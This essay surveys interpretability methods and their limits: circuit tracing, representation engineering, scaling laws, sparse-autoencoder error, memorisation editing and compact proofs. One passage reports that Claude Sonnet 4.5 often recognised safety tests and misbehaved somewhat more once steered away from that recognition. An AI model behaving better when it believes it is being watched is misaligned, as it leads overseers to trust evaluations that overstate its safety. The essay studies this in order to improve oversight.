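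The comparison somewhat favors the new method, as Gao partly acknowledges. The GPT-2 researchers had to explain an existing model, while his team trained new models to be easy to explain. Matching quotation marks may also be simpler than working out who received a drink. But the stricter ablation test makes the improvement harder to dismiss.

Gao also thinks detailed understanding would last longer than other safety methods. A programmer who adds print statements to a faulty program learns a little from each run and may form the wrong idea of the problem. With a debugger, she can stop the program and look at everything, and she often finds that several of her assumptions were wrong. Similarly, someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

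One critic replied that the goal is out of reach even if nobody has to hold the whole model in mind. To answer a single question with certainty, a researcher would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns the answer. The critic had once hoped that good informal arguments could do this, but grew less optimistic because of self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer. This is a strong objection to claims of assurance but a weaker one to answering questions on demand, since an answer can be useful and usually right without proof that it has no exceptions.

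### Following one prediction through a large model

Circuit tracing, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, gives up some of this rigour so that it can work on production models, the ones companies offer to customers. It begins by training transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding the layer's activations. They do this using features that are mostly inactive at any one time. Substituting transcoders for the original neuron layers gives a replacement model whose parts are easier to read.

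In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, a replacement model for GPT-2 small, built from transcoders with 589,824 features, reached a token accuracy of only 59%. Researchers therefore correct the replacement model separately for each prompt. If a layer's true output at some point is 10 and the transcoders predict 8, an error node adds the missing 2. With all the error nodes in place, the corrected model's output on that prompt exactly matches the original's.

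The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of how the prompt led to one predicted token. It has nodes for the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the possible next tokens. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, the strength of each link is the activation of the source multiplied by a weight:

A = a × w

A feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to a later feature contributes 1 to it. Researchers delete the weak links, then work out what the remaining features do together.

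An error node shows how much the transcoders missed and where it went, but not what it was, so it could contain an important step of the computation. Anthropic's researchers reported that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That is impressive for a model that nobody simplified in advance, but on the other three quarters the parts did not add up to a satisfying explanation.

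Goodfire's replication shows why even a good graph isn't a general account of the model. The prompt was "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 should complete with a number above 11. As expected, the graph contained features that favour larger numbers. Goodfire then tried about 100 other starting years. One influential feature mostly favoured numbers above 60 whatever the starting year, so it would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another contributed only when the starting year was between 1706 and 1714. A different prompt would presumably have led to different features. Someone who had seen only this graph could easily have mistaken the features in it for a general mechanism for comparing numbers.

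Each graph shows how features connect on a single prompt, not across the whole network's behavior. Researchers could in principle replace the separate graphs with one map that holds for every prompt. Gao and colleagues point out that such a map is very noisy, so clean circuits appear only when researchers trace one prompt at a time. Circuit tracing also doesn't fully explain why an attention head reads from one earlier token rather than another.

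### From one token to many

A model that writes a 500-token answer makes 500 predictions, and each would need its own graph. The predictions also depend on each other, because the model reads the tokens it has already written. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) points out that part of a prompt may influence the final answer only through something the model wrote in between. For example, if a model reads a price, writes down the price with tax and then decides whether the total is affordable, a trace of the last step may lead back only to the total. To handle this, some recent methods add up influence over a whole stretch of the answer, then follow it back through the intermediate tokens for a limited number of steps.

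Two other papers reduce the amount to trace. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces only selected tokens of a model's written reasoning and builds a compact graph for each sentence. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compares a reasoning model with the model it was built from and explains only the difference. When the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and reconsidered, its graph consisted mainly of features that promote "Wait" and features that respond to the prompt's formatting. The graphs looked similar whether the model reconsidered in the middle of its reasoning or seemed to have been confused by a typo.

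This is a sensible way to save work, but it treats everything the original model does as background. All these methods also explain only one answer at a time, and none can predict what an agent will do over several hours of work.

### Parts that matter only in combination

Neel Nanda's main worry about reading neurons one at a time is that harmless ones may do something harmful together. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects, which could be part of a plan to take over the world when active alongside a neuron for socks.

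The example is silly, but a network can easily contain such a combination. Let p and s be the activations of the two neurons, each either 0 or 1, and suppose a third neuron computes this:

ReLU(p + s − 1)

Suppose a neuron outputs 1 when two other neurons are both active and 0 when only one is. Someone who switches on each of the two alone will see no effect. Wang and colleagues found a real case of parts that matter mainly together. GPT-2 still chose the right name when they ablated any one of its neuron layers after the first, but it couldn't when they ablated all of those layers at once.

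Testing every combination is not an option. GPT-2 XL, which is tiny by current standards, has 307,200 neurons:

| Neurons tested together | Number of combinations | Time at a million tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 307,200 | 0.3 seconds |
| 2 | 47 billion | 13 hours |
| 3 | 4.8 million billion | 153 years |
| 4 | 370 billion billion | 12 million years |

The number of possible on-off combinations of the network's neurons has 92,477 digits, so even a perfect record of tests on single neurons covers almost none of what the network could do.

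The best reply is that a combination has no effect unless something later in the network responds to it. A researcher who examined the third neuron's inputs would find that it needs both pointed objects and socks to activate. Finding every case like it would require examining only 307,200 neurons. In a sparse model of the same size, where each neuron received input from 40 others, there would be 780 pairs of inputs per neuron. Testing the network's roughly 240 million pairs would take four minutes instead of 13 hours.

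This reply works when a single later part detects the combination. It fails when the effect is spread over thousands of later parts, each of which changes too little for anyone to notice. Researchers can search for such cases with methods like the one that exposed the gaps in the GPT-2 circuit, or the adversarial search that Braun and colleagues used on their decomposition. These methods are much better than random tests, but failing to find a case doesn't prove that none exists. This may not matter much for predicting ordinary behaviour, since a combination that almost never occurs has almost no effect on the average, but Nanda's objection still holds when the goal is assurance.

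### Whether anything sound lies above the features

The other objection is that the explained parts may not add up to any accurate higher-level description of the network. Some AI safety researchers suspect that features, and simple functions of features, are the highest level at which a large network can be described accurately, and that anything more abstract would be a very leaky abstraction. If they are right, Premise 2 fails, because its layers of macro-description would stop one step above the parts.

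This can't be true of every network. The description "it adds angles on five circles" is above the level of single features, and it fits the addition network better than that network's own noise does. The evidence is less clear for language models. The rule that GPT-2 outputs whichever name occurs only once doesn't apply when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues wrote such texts by adding a sentence about Mary's good day just before the one in which John hands over the milk. GPT-2 gave the wrong name a higher probability on 23% of these texts, compared with 0.7% normally. The rule correctly suggested where the model would have trouble, but not which name it would choose.

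One reply to the sceptics is that people already have useful abstractions for humans, animals, companies and markets. Nobody can predict everything a dog will do, but its owner knows that it may bite if a stranger takes its food. The sceptics answer that such descriptions are far from complete, and that by "sound" they meant something that accurately predicts all of a system's behaviour. Their opponents would gladly give up that accuracy to know which new situations might be dangerous, which a list of features doesn't reveal. The two sides now disagree mainly about the standard, since an imperfect abstraction can be good enough to warn people about a dog but can't guarantee that it will never bite.

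The higher levels may come from the researchers themselves. In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) argue that features, circuits and graphs are simplified stand-ins for a model, and that people have to add their own abstractions to make them readable, which they may then mistake for the model's. Gao and colleagues have a similar concern about circuits built from learned features. The best defence is successful prediction, as with the V-shape reading of the cat-and-car neuron. Anyone looking at the bracket circuit could have said that it counts brackets, but only the more exact description, that it averages them, led to the prediction that long lists would break it.

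## Describing a network from the top without its mechanisms

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott think a network should be studied from the top down, whereas researchers who trace circuits start with small parts and work upwards. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that a network is a complex system, and that scientists study such systems first at the highest level where they can find regular behaviour.

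Meteorologists predict the weather without tracing molecules, and few psychologists explain behavior by adding up the contribution of every neuron. Weather is the better example because meteorologists have a good higher-level theory, with equations that predict tomorrow's wind from today's pressure, temperature and wind. Psychologists have nothing comparable, and Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves point out that drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next. Starting from the top works well once somebody has found a good high-level description, but the success of weather forecasting doesn't show that neural networks have one.

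Hendrycks and Hiscott also say it would be hopeless to study biology by starting from subatomic particles. But biologists spend much of their time on cells and proteins, which are at an intermediate level, as features and circuits are in a network.

They also cite the field's record. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on a different set of texts it responded most strongly to other kinds. In 2023, a team at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that handled one task. Those parts did worse when the team slightly changed the task's format. These are good reasons to distrust quick labels and narrow circuits, but the addition network shows that a mechanism can pass hard tests.

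Hendrycks and Hiscott emphasise that a model often keeps most of its behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, and they conclude that the organisation of the parts matters far more than any part in isolation. They give no figures, but the claim is plausible, because removing a layer leaves everything else in the residual stream for later layers to use.

But a layer can be important even if the model works without it, as GPT-2's neuron layers were when it chose between names. An airliner can fly on one of its two engines, but an explanation of how it flies still has to include the engines.

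### Finding a direction and pushing along it

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend a method called representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons. To find a pattern for honesty, researchers could do the following:

1. Collect contrasting examples, such as the same questions with an instruction to answer honestly and with an instruction to lie.
2. Run the model on all of them and record the activations at one layer.
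3. Subtract the average activations for the dishonest examples from the average for the honest ones, and scale the result to length 1. This is the simplest way to find a direction that separates the two groups.
4. To read the direction in a new text, multiply each activation by the matching number in the direction and add up the results.
5. To push the model along the direction, add a multiple of it to the activations while the model is writing.

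Suppose the layer has only two neurons, with average activations of 5 and 2 for honest answers and 1 and −1 for dishonest ones. The differences are 4 and 3, which become a direction of 0.8 and 0.6 when scaled to length 1. The honest average has a reading of 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2, and the dishonest average has a reading of 0.2. A new answer with activations of 4 and 1 has a reading of 3.8, which is closer to the honest average. Adding twice the direction changes its activations to 5.6 and 2.2 and raises the reading to 5.8.

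The method doesn't require knowing how the model computes any of this. According to AI Frontiers, researchers have used it to make models more honest and more resistant to attack, and to make them unlearn knowledge with dangerous uses.

But the direction captures whatever differs between the two sets of examples. If the honest answers are also more polite, it will partly measure politeness. Researchers can check for this by testing it on polite lies. They have a harder time finding out why pushing a model along the direction works. Suppose the push leads to fewer false statements. The model may be drawing more on accurate information it learned in training, or it may be making fewer claims of any kind. Either change would improve its score on many tests, but the second won't help a user who needs an answer.

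Researchers also have to choose the concept before they collect the examples, so this procedure can't find a feature that nobody was looking for, as an autoencoder sometimes does.

### Laws for the average error

Scaling laws leave out even the activations. They concern a model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over a text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. In its simplest form, the law is:

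L = a / C^b

where L is the loss, C is the amount of computation used in training, and a and b are constants that researchers measure. In 2020, the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues estimated b at about 0.05 for language models. Ten times as much computation then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so the loss falls by 11%. Halving it takes 2^20 times as much computation, or about a million times. Other versions of the law add a constant for the part of the loss that no model can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

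A curve like this summarises measurements without explaining them. Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a theory built from first principles is emerging, which they propose to call learning mechanics. They compare scaling laws to Kepler's laws and other simple laws that physicists found by measurement. Their other evidence includes simplified limits (such as infinitely wide networks), methods for separating out the effects of training settings, and behaviour that recurs across many different networks.

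They also point to networks simple enough for exact mathematics, such as those without ReLU or any similar rule. The smallest interesting one multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Suppose its output should equal its input, so that the product s of the two weights should be 1. If the weights start out equal and positive and gradient descent takes very small steps, s changes at this rate, in suitable units of time:

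ds/dt = 2s(1 − s)

Starting from 0.01, s reaches 0.07 after one unit of time, 0.36 after two, 0.80 after three and 0.97 after four. Learning starts slowly because each weight has an effect only through the other, and both are small. The rise that follows looks sudden, although the same equation holds throughout.

Jamie Simon and colleagues want a theory that describes the process of training and broad statistics of the result, rather than everything in a network. They prefer accurate predictions of the average case to guarantees about the worst. They hope the theory will become the physics of deep learning, with mechanistic interpretability as its biology, and expect each to support the other. Researchers would still have to study the mechanisms of particular networks, but the theory might help them identify which features of those networks to expect from training in general.

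### When the loss began to fall faster

In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten. A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would take more than six years at the old rate and less than eleven months at the new one.

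Extending the old line would have given a badly wrong prediction. But that line relates loss to the date, whereas a scaling law relates it to computation. If b is 0.05 and nothing else changes, reducing the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 takes (0.90 / 0.76)^20, or about 29, times as much computation. The true figure for OpenAI's code could be very different, since b may have another value there and some of the loss may be impossible to remove. Still, a company that suddenly used far more computation could depart from the old line while still following the scaling law. So could a company that found better training methods, which change the law's constants.

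The available explanations are of this kind. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. On the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. By this account, solving the problem let OpenAI apply two years of accumulated research and a reserve of computing power all at once. The commenter doesn't claim to know this is true, but thinks other explanations should have to explain the acceleration better.

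The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but mentions a concern that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it can't explain a break in 2026. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's losses also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly.

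A change in conditions is therefore more likely than a broken law. OpenAI's plot can't show which happened, because it gives release dates rather than computation. Either way, a scaling law could not have predicted when the break would come, because that depended on what people at OpenAI would discover and build.

### What the loss leaves out

Even with a perfect forecast of the loss, we could not predict what a model will be able to do. Pachocki reports that GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and that GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written reasoning. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He stresses that it wasn't clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

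Models with the same loss can also differ greatly in ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, now writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that the loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. In this later stage of training, a model tries tasks such as writing code and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits it with much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests:

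| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A model's text-prediction loss is therefore not enough to determine its ability, because it leaves out details that make a large difference.

The break of early 2026 doesn't appear in two indexes of capability either. Researchers at METR hypothesize that models differ both in how well they predict one token and in how well they use many tokens to solve a problem. Progress in using many tokens could raise test scores while the loss hardly changes. Researchers will need to look at more than the loss to test this hypothesis.

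### Several levels at once

Neuroscientists have long had a similar choice between behaviour and mechanism. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, recommend studying both, using three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for the brain. Their example is a cash register:

| Level | Question | Answer for a cash register |
|---|---|---|
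| Computation | What does it do? | It adds prices |
| Algorithm | What steps and representations does it use? | It adds decimal digits from the right and carries |
| Implementation | Which physical parts carry out the steps? | Gears or electronic circuits |

Each level needs its own tools. Behavioural experiments can establish what a system does, while finding its circuits requires interventions on its parts. No level is enough by itself. Biologists have mapped all the neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and their connections, but they couldn't explain how the worm behaves from the map alone.

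Findings at one level also narrow the search at the others. Suppose a cash register stores its totals as eight binary digits, so it can't hold a number above 255 and shows 200 + 100 as 44. Someone who knew only that it adds prices would have no reason to expect this error, but if they learned how it stores numbers, they would know to test sums above 255.

For deception in a language model, the top level covers what counts as lying and what makes the model do it. The middle level covers how the model represents the truth and an intention to deceive, and how it combines them. The lowest level covers which layers and attention heads are responsible. In 2024, He and colleagues thought that interpretability researchers had concentrated on the lowest level and neglected the top one. Their proposal keeps the most useful part of the top-down view, since it is hard to recognise a mechanism for lying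 without a clear idea of what lying is, but it gives no reason to study only the top level.

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind prefers to choose the level of analysis to suit the problem. In March 2025 the team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, which had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott took this as evidence that the field should put fewer resources into mechanisms. Nanda's team instead proposed, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published late that year, that researchers choose a concrete safety problem, try the simplest method that might solve it, and judge the method by its results on a task they can check. The method could involve finding a direction or a circuit, or just reading what the model writes.

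One of the team's examples is an experiment at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised safety tests as tests, so its good behaviour in them was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Researchers used contrasting prompts to find directions in the model's activations associated with this recognition. When they steered the model away from those directions, it misbehaved somewhat more often. They did not need to know how the model recognises a test to learn that the original results had been too favourable.

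This is a strong case for simple methods, but it doesn't remove the need to study mechanisms. A hard enough push in any direction can disturb a model, so the model might misbehave for reasons unrelated to recognising tests. Researchers can partly check this by pushing equally hard in random directions. They would need local analysis to follow the original push through the later layers and find out what it changed.

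## What remains unexplained, and whether it matters

The argument's last premise is that whatever the explanations leave out is small or harmless. Every method so far has left something out, such as the error nodes in circuit tracing or the neurons that nobody could label. We need a way to measure these omissions to judge whether they matter.

### A rule and its exceptions

Suppose a factory safety valve has ten sensors, each on or off. A table lists whether the valve opens for each of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations of sensor readings. The table takes 1,024 bits, one for each yes or no.

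Now suppose an engineer finds a rule that takes 40 bits to write down and gives the right answer for 1,000 of the combinations. To recover the whole table, she also needs a list of the 24 exceptions. The number of ways to choose 24 entries out of 1,024 is:

1,024! / (24! × 1,000!) ≈ 2^161

Naming the 24 exceptions one by one would take 10 bits each, or 240 in all. Their order doesn't matter, which saves 79 bits, so the list takes about 161. The rule and the list together take about 201 bits and replace the original 1,024.

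This is a two-part description. Statisticians use such descriptions to choose between explanations, preferring the one with the shortest total. Lengthening the rule is worthwhile only if it removes more bits from the list of exceptions than it adds to the rule. For example, if the engineer finds that 16 of the exceptions follow a second rule of 20 bits, she has only eight left to list, which takes about 65 bits. The total falls from 201 bits to 125.

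Most people would rather drop the list of exceptions and explain the system with the 40-bit rule alone, which is right for 97.7% of the combinations. But the rule is wrong about every exception, and one of those may be the combination in which the valve fails to open and the boiler explodes. Spot checks would probably miss that combination. A random sample of 100 combinations has a 92% chance of including at least one exception, but less than a 10% chance of including that one.

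Whether the remainder is small depends on how we measure it. The exceptions are 2.3% of the answers, but listing them takes up 80% of the description.

In his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*, Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system at IBM, distinguished two kinds of complexity in software. Essential complexity comes from the problem a program has to solve. If a tax law has 24 special cases, every correct tax program has to include them. Accidental complexity comes from the way people happen to write the program. Brooks warned that descriptions that leave out a program's complexity often leave out its essence.

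The valve's exceptions could be essential or accidental. Its designers may have wanted it to stay closed in 24 unusual situations, or somebody may have wired it badly. The table would be the same either way. Accidental exceptions can be as dangerous as essential ones, so we can't ignore part of a system merely because nobody intended it.

### Patterns that only some observers can find

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use two-part descriptions to measure how much structure an observer with limited computing power can find in data. Among all the programs that run within a time limit, they choose the program P that makes this total as small as possible:

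length of P + average of log₂(1 / P(X))

Here P(X) is the probability the program assigns to the data X. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, which measures structure. The second term measures what stays unpredictable. In the valve table, roughly 40 bits are structure and 161 are unpredictable.

The time limit matters because the same data can look orderly to one observer and random to another. A pseudorandom number generator turns a short secret number, the seed, into a long sequence of digits. Anyone with the seed can reproduce the sequence with a short program. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer who lacks the seed and can run only reasonably fast programs, a good generator's output has almost no structure and is almost entirely unpredictable.

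Having less computing power can also lead an observer to find more structure. In Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton, some shapes stay put and others travel and collide. An observer with unlimited computing power needs only the game's short rules. Someone who can't run the rules for long enough does better by learning the kinds of shape and how each behaves, which takes a longer description than the rules.

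So when a researcher finds no pattern in what a model's explanation leaves out, her methods may be too limited to find one. She also can't expect to prove that there is no pattern. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that for any fixed system of axioms, there is a limit beyond which it can't prove that a particular string of bits has no shorter description. Finzi and colleagues say this limit is often no more than a few thousand, which in bits is about a paragraph of text, whereas leading AI models take up terabytes. So nobody could prove that such a model lacks a complete description a few pages long, although a program that short might take an absurdly long time to run.

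### Four kinds of remainder

What an explanation of a network leaves out can be of four kinds.

| Kind | Example | Effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Activity outside the five circles in the addition network | None, or a slight improvement |
| Memorised detail | A speech that a model can recite | Mistakes where someone needs that detail |
| Structure not yet found | The addition network's neuron layer, before researchers explained it | Unknown until someone finds the structure |
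| Structure with no short description | A decision that depends on thousands of weak clues in no simple way | Mistakes that no short rule predicts |

Premise 3 is true of noise and often true of memorised detail, since a list of harmless facts is harmless. The other two kinds are a bigger problem, partly because nobody can tell them apart in advance. Both look like a long list of exceptions until somebody finds a rule that replaces the list, and such a rule may exist even if nobody finds it.

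### What autoencoders leave out

Researchers can exactly measure one part of what remains unexplained, which they call dark matter. It is the difference between a model's activations and a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tests how much of this error can be predicted from weighted sums of the original activations.

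The test can reveal features that the autoencoder has missed. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the autoencoder has learned a direction only for the first. It reconstructs activations of 3 and 4 as 3 and 0, so its error is 0 and 4. The error on the second neuron always equals that neuron's activation, so a weighted sum of the activations can predict it perfectly. But if the error were 1 whenever the two activations had the same sign and −1 otherwise, a weighted sum would predict it poorly.

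In open models from Google and Meta, weighted sums predicted about half of the error and over 90% of its size. The unpredictable half, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, seems to be different in kind. In the middle layers that they studied most closely, larger autoencoders had less of the predictable error than smaller ones but about as much nonlinear error. New autoencoders trained on the nonlinear error copied it less well than those trained on the predictable error, and their latents were somewhat harder to label. Restoring the nonlinear error improved the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest, so it wasn't just noise.

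The predictable half of the error probably consists largely of structure not yet found. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports this view. Autoencoders trained only on clinical text had less error on such text than general-purpose ones, and a larger share of their remaining error was nonlinear. The narrower subject apparently let them learn features that a general autoencoder had missed.

It is still unclear what the nonlinear half consists of. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that researchers use "dark matter" for several quantities. The error can include both structure that doesn't suit a sparse list of features and mistakes in fitting the autoencoder. The survey describes dense structure as only a proposed cause of the error, because nobody has yet identified such structure in the error from a trained model.

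A smaller error doesn't necessarily mean a better explanation. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. Three types reproduced about 67% of the variation, which would normally count as fairly good, but they recovered almost none of the features, and one of them found only three. The fourth type found nearly all of them. When some features were more common than others, even the best type found only 43%, and all four missed the rarer ones, which is a problem if the aim is to find rare, dangerous behaviour.

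Percentages can also make an explanation look better than it is. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, which rises to 3 when researchers replace one layer's activations with the autoencoder's copy, and to 13 when they replace them with zeros. The copy avoids 10 of the 11 units of added loss, or 91%. But if loss follows a scaling law with an exponent of 0.05, training a model to a loss of 2 takes about 3,300 times (1.5^20) as much computation as training one to a loss of 3. When OpenAI researchers inserted an autoencoder with 16 million latents into GPT-4, GPT-4's predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

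### Separating memorised text from reasoning

Memorised detail is easier to identify, because each piece of it matters for very few texts. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used this fact to separate memorised detail from the rest of a model in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They split tables of weights into directions and estimated the loss curvature of each direction, meaning how sharply the loss rises when the weights change slightly in that direction.

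Suppose one direction matters only for reciting one poem. Its curvature is 100 on the poem and 0 on 999 other texts, so its average is 0.1. Another direction helps with grammar and has a curvature of 1 on all 1,000 texts, so its average is 1. Removing the directions with the lowest average curvature should therefore remove memorised text first.

Merullo and colleagues did this in three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. They chose passages from its training data that it could almost always continue word for word. After the edit, it could do so for only 3.4% of them. Other abilities survived to very different degrees:

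| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

On a word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as before, but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had memorised sums like this one or whether exact arithmetic needs directions that few other tasks use. When the model recalled facts, its accuracy fell most on the rarest ones. It fell by 78% for naming company CEOs but hardly changed for naming a country's largest city.

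They also edited an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its images. The model could learn these labels only by memorising them. After the edit, it reproduced 3.5% of them, down from 82%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67% to 71.7%, so what they removed had been making the model less accurate.

The results for language models are less reassuring. People rely on models to do arithmetic, yet arithmetic uses directions that look unimportant when curvature is averaged over many inputs. A mechanism that made a model misbehave on one input in a million would also have almost no curvature on average. Curvature roughly measures how widely a model uses a direction, but it doesn't measure how much harm that direction could do.

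Curvature is also a poor guide to individual items. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measured a related curvature in image generators, based on changes to the image instead of the weights. This curvature marked the point in training when a model began to memorise, but didn't reflect the number of copies of any one image.

### Could a paragraph explain a terabyte?

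In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott give a general reason to expect much of a model to remain unexplained. They argue that people want an explanation they can grasp, ideally one that fits in short-term memory, whereas a leading model takes up terabytes. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model could probably have been far smaller. They quote a 2018 interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, programmers would have solved the problem long ago.

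The argument first assumes that an explanation has to be very short. This is true if one person has to hold all of it in mind, but nobody understands Linux that way. A one-gigabyte reference work, or about 1,700 ordinary books, would be a thousand times smaller than a one-terabyte model, and a researcher could consult it to answer particular questions.

The next assumption is that anyone could turn a short explanation into a small model. One problem is that explanations rely on what their readers already know. The label "text in French" takes only 14 characters because the reader knows what French is. A program that recognises French needs that knowledge too.

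Another problem is that a short description can take enormous computing power to use. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, whose large network learned to play from only the rules of the game and a training procedure, both of which are short. The rules, the procedure and the random numbers used in training determine the whole network. But anyone who wanted to use this description to choose a move would first have to repeat the training. The description also doesn't help anyone understand the network, because it doesn't explain what the training produced.

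Finally, the argument assumes that a far smaller model couldn't do the same job. This is very likely true of a model's full performance, since a company that could shrink its model a billionfold would save a lot of money. It is less clear that a far smaller model couldn't match part of that performance. For example, a model with 100 billion parameters might have a loss of 2, and a 300-kilobyte manual might explain how to reach a loss of 2.5. With the same exponent of 0.05, reaching a loss of 2.5 takes about 1/87 of the computation needed to reach 2. Nobody knows whether such a manual exists, but it would explain what a much weaker model can do, which could still include most of the ordinary answers.

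The valve had a manual of this kind, because a 40-bit rule gave most of the answers while the exceptions took up most of the description. Hendrycks and Hiscott accept that researchers can compress models by identifying core features, but object that this loses the edge cases, where the risks often are. They also cite the psychologist Bob Rehder's warning that trying to explain things can lead people to look for general patterns and overlook exceptions.

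The compression argument is a convincing case against a complete one-paragraph explanation, but few researchers expect to find one. It doesn't rule out a complete explanation that fills a library, or a short one that covers the usual cases. The objection about edge cases is more serious because it applies to any explanation that leaves out the exceptions, whatever its length.

### Ruling out hidden structure

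Even a large unexplained remainder might be harmless, but someone would have to show that it is. The critic who replied to Leo Gao's essay thinks this makes certainty impossible, because answering even a single question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere in the model, and that takes all of the model's detail.

Suppose somebody asks whether the valve ever opens while sensor 3 is off. The rule implies that it doesn't. To be certain, the engineer needs a list of the 24 exceptions, or she has to check all 512 combinations in which sensor 3 is off. A question about a single combination is much easier, because she can look up that entry, just as a researcher can run a network on one input. The critic's argument is strongest for questions about inputs that nobody has tried.

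We can sometimes prove that hidden structure doesn't change a network's answer, even if we don't understand that structure. Suppose the explained parts of a network favour the right answer by 10 units, and somebody proves that the other parts can't change the result by more than 6 units. The network is then certain to give the right answer, although nobody knows what the other parts do. Researchers have tried to find such limits in small networks.

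### Proofs that assume the worst

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had a single attention head and no layers of neurons. The head gives more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies what it attends to. For the list 3, 5, 9, 10, it gives about 77% of its attention to the 10 and 22% to the 9, and the network outputs 10.

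There are about 16.8 million possible lists, so the simplest proof of the network's accuracy is to run it on all of them. Shorter proofs use the explanation of how the network works. Because attention takes weighted averages, a network that is right on certain simple lists must also be right on mixtures of them. For example, if it handles [50, 20, 20, 30] and [50, 7, 7, 30] correctly, along with a few similar lists, it will also handle [50, 20, 7, 30] correctly. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the network with approximations and assume that whatever is left out reduces accuracy as much as possible.

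| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simple lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use approximations as well | 2 million | 70.2% |

These are averages over 151 trained networks. The true accuracy is 99.9% in every row. Shorter proofs guarantee less only because they assume the worst case for whatever they leave out. Guarantees also tended to be stronger for networks that matched the explanation more closely. The length of a proof and the strength of its guarantee are therefore a fairly objective measure of how good the underlying explanation is.

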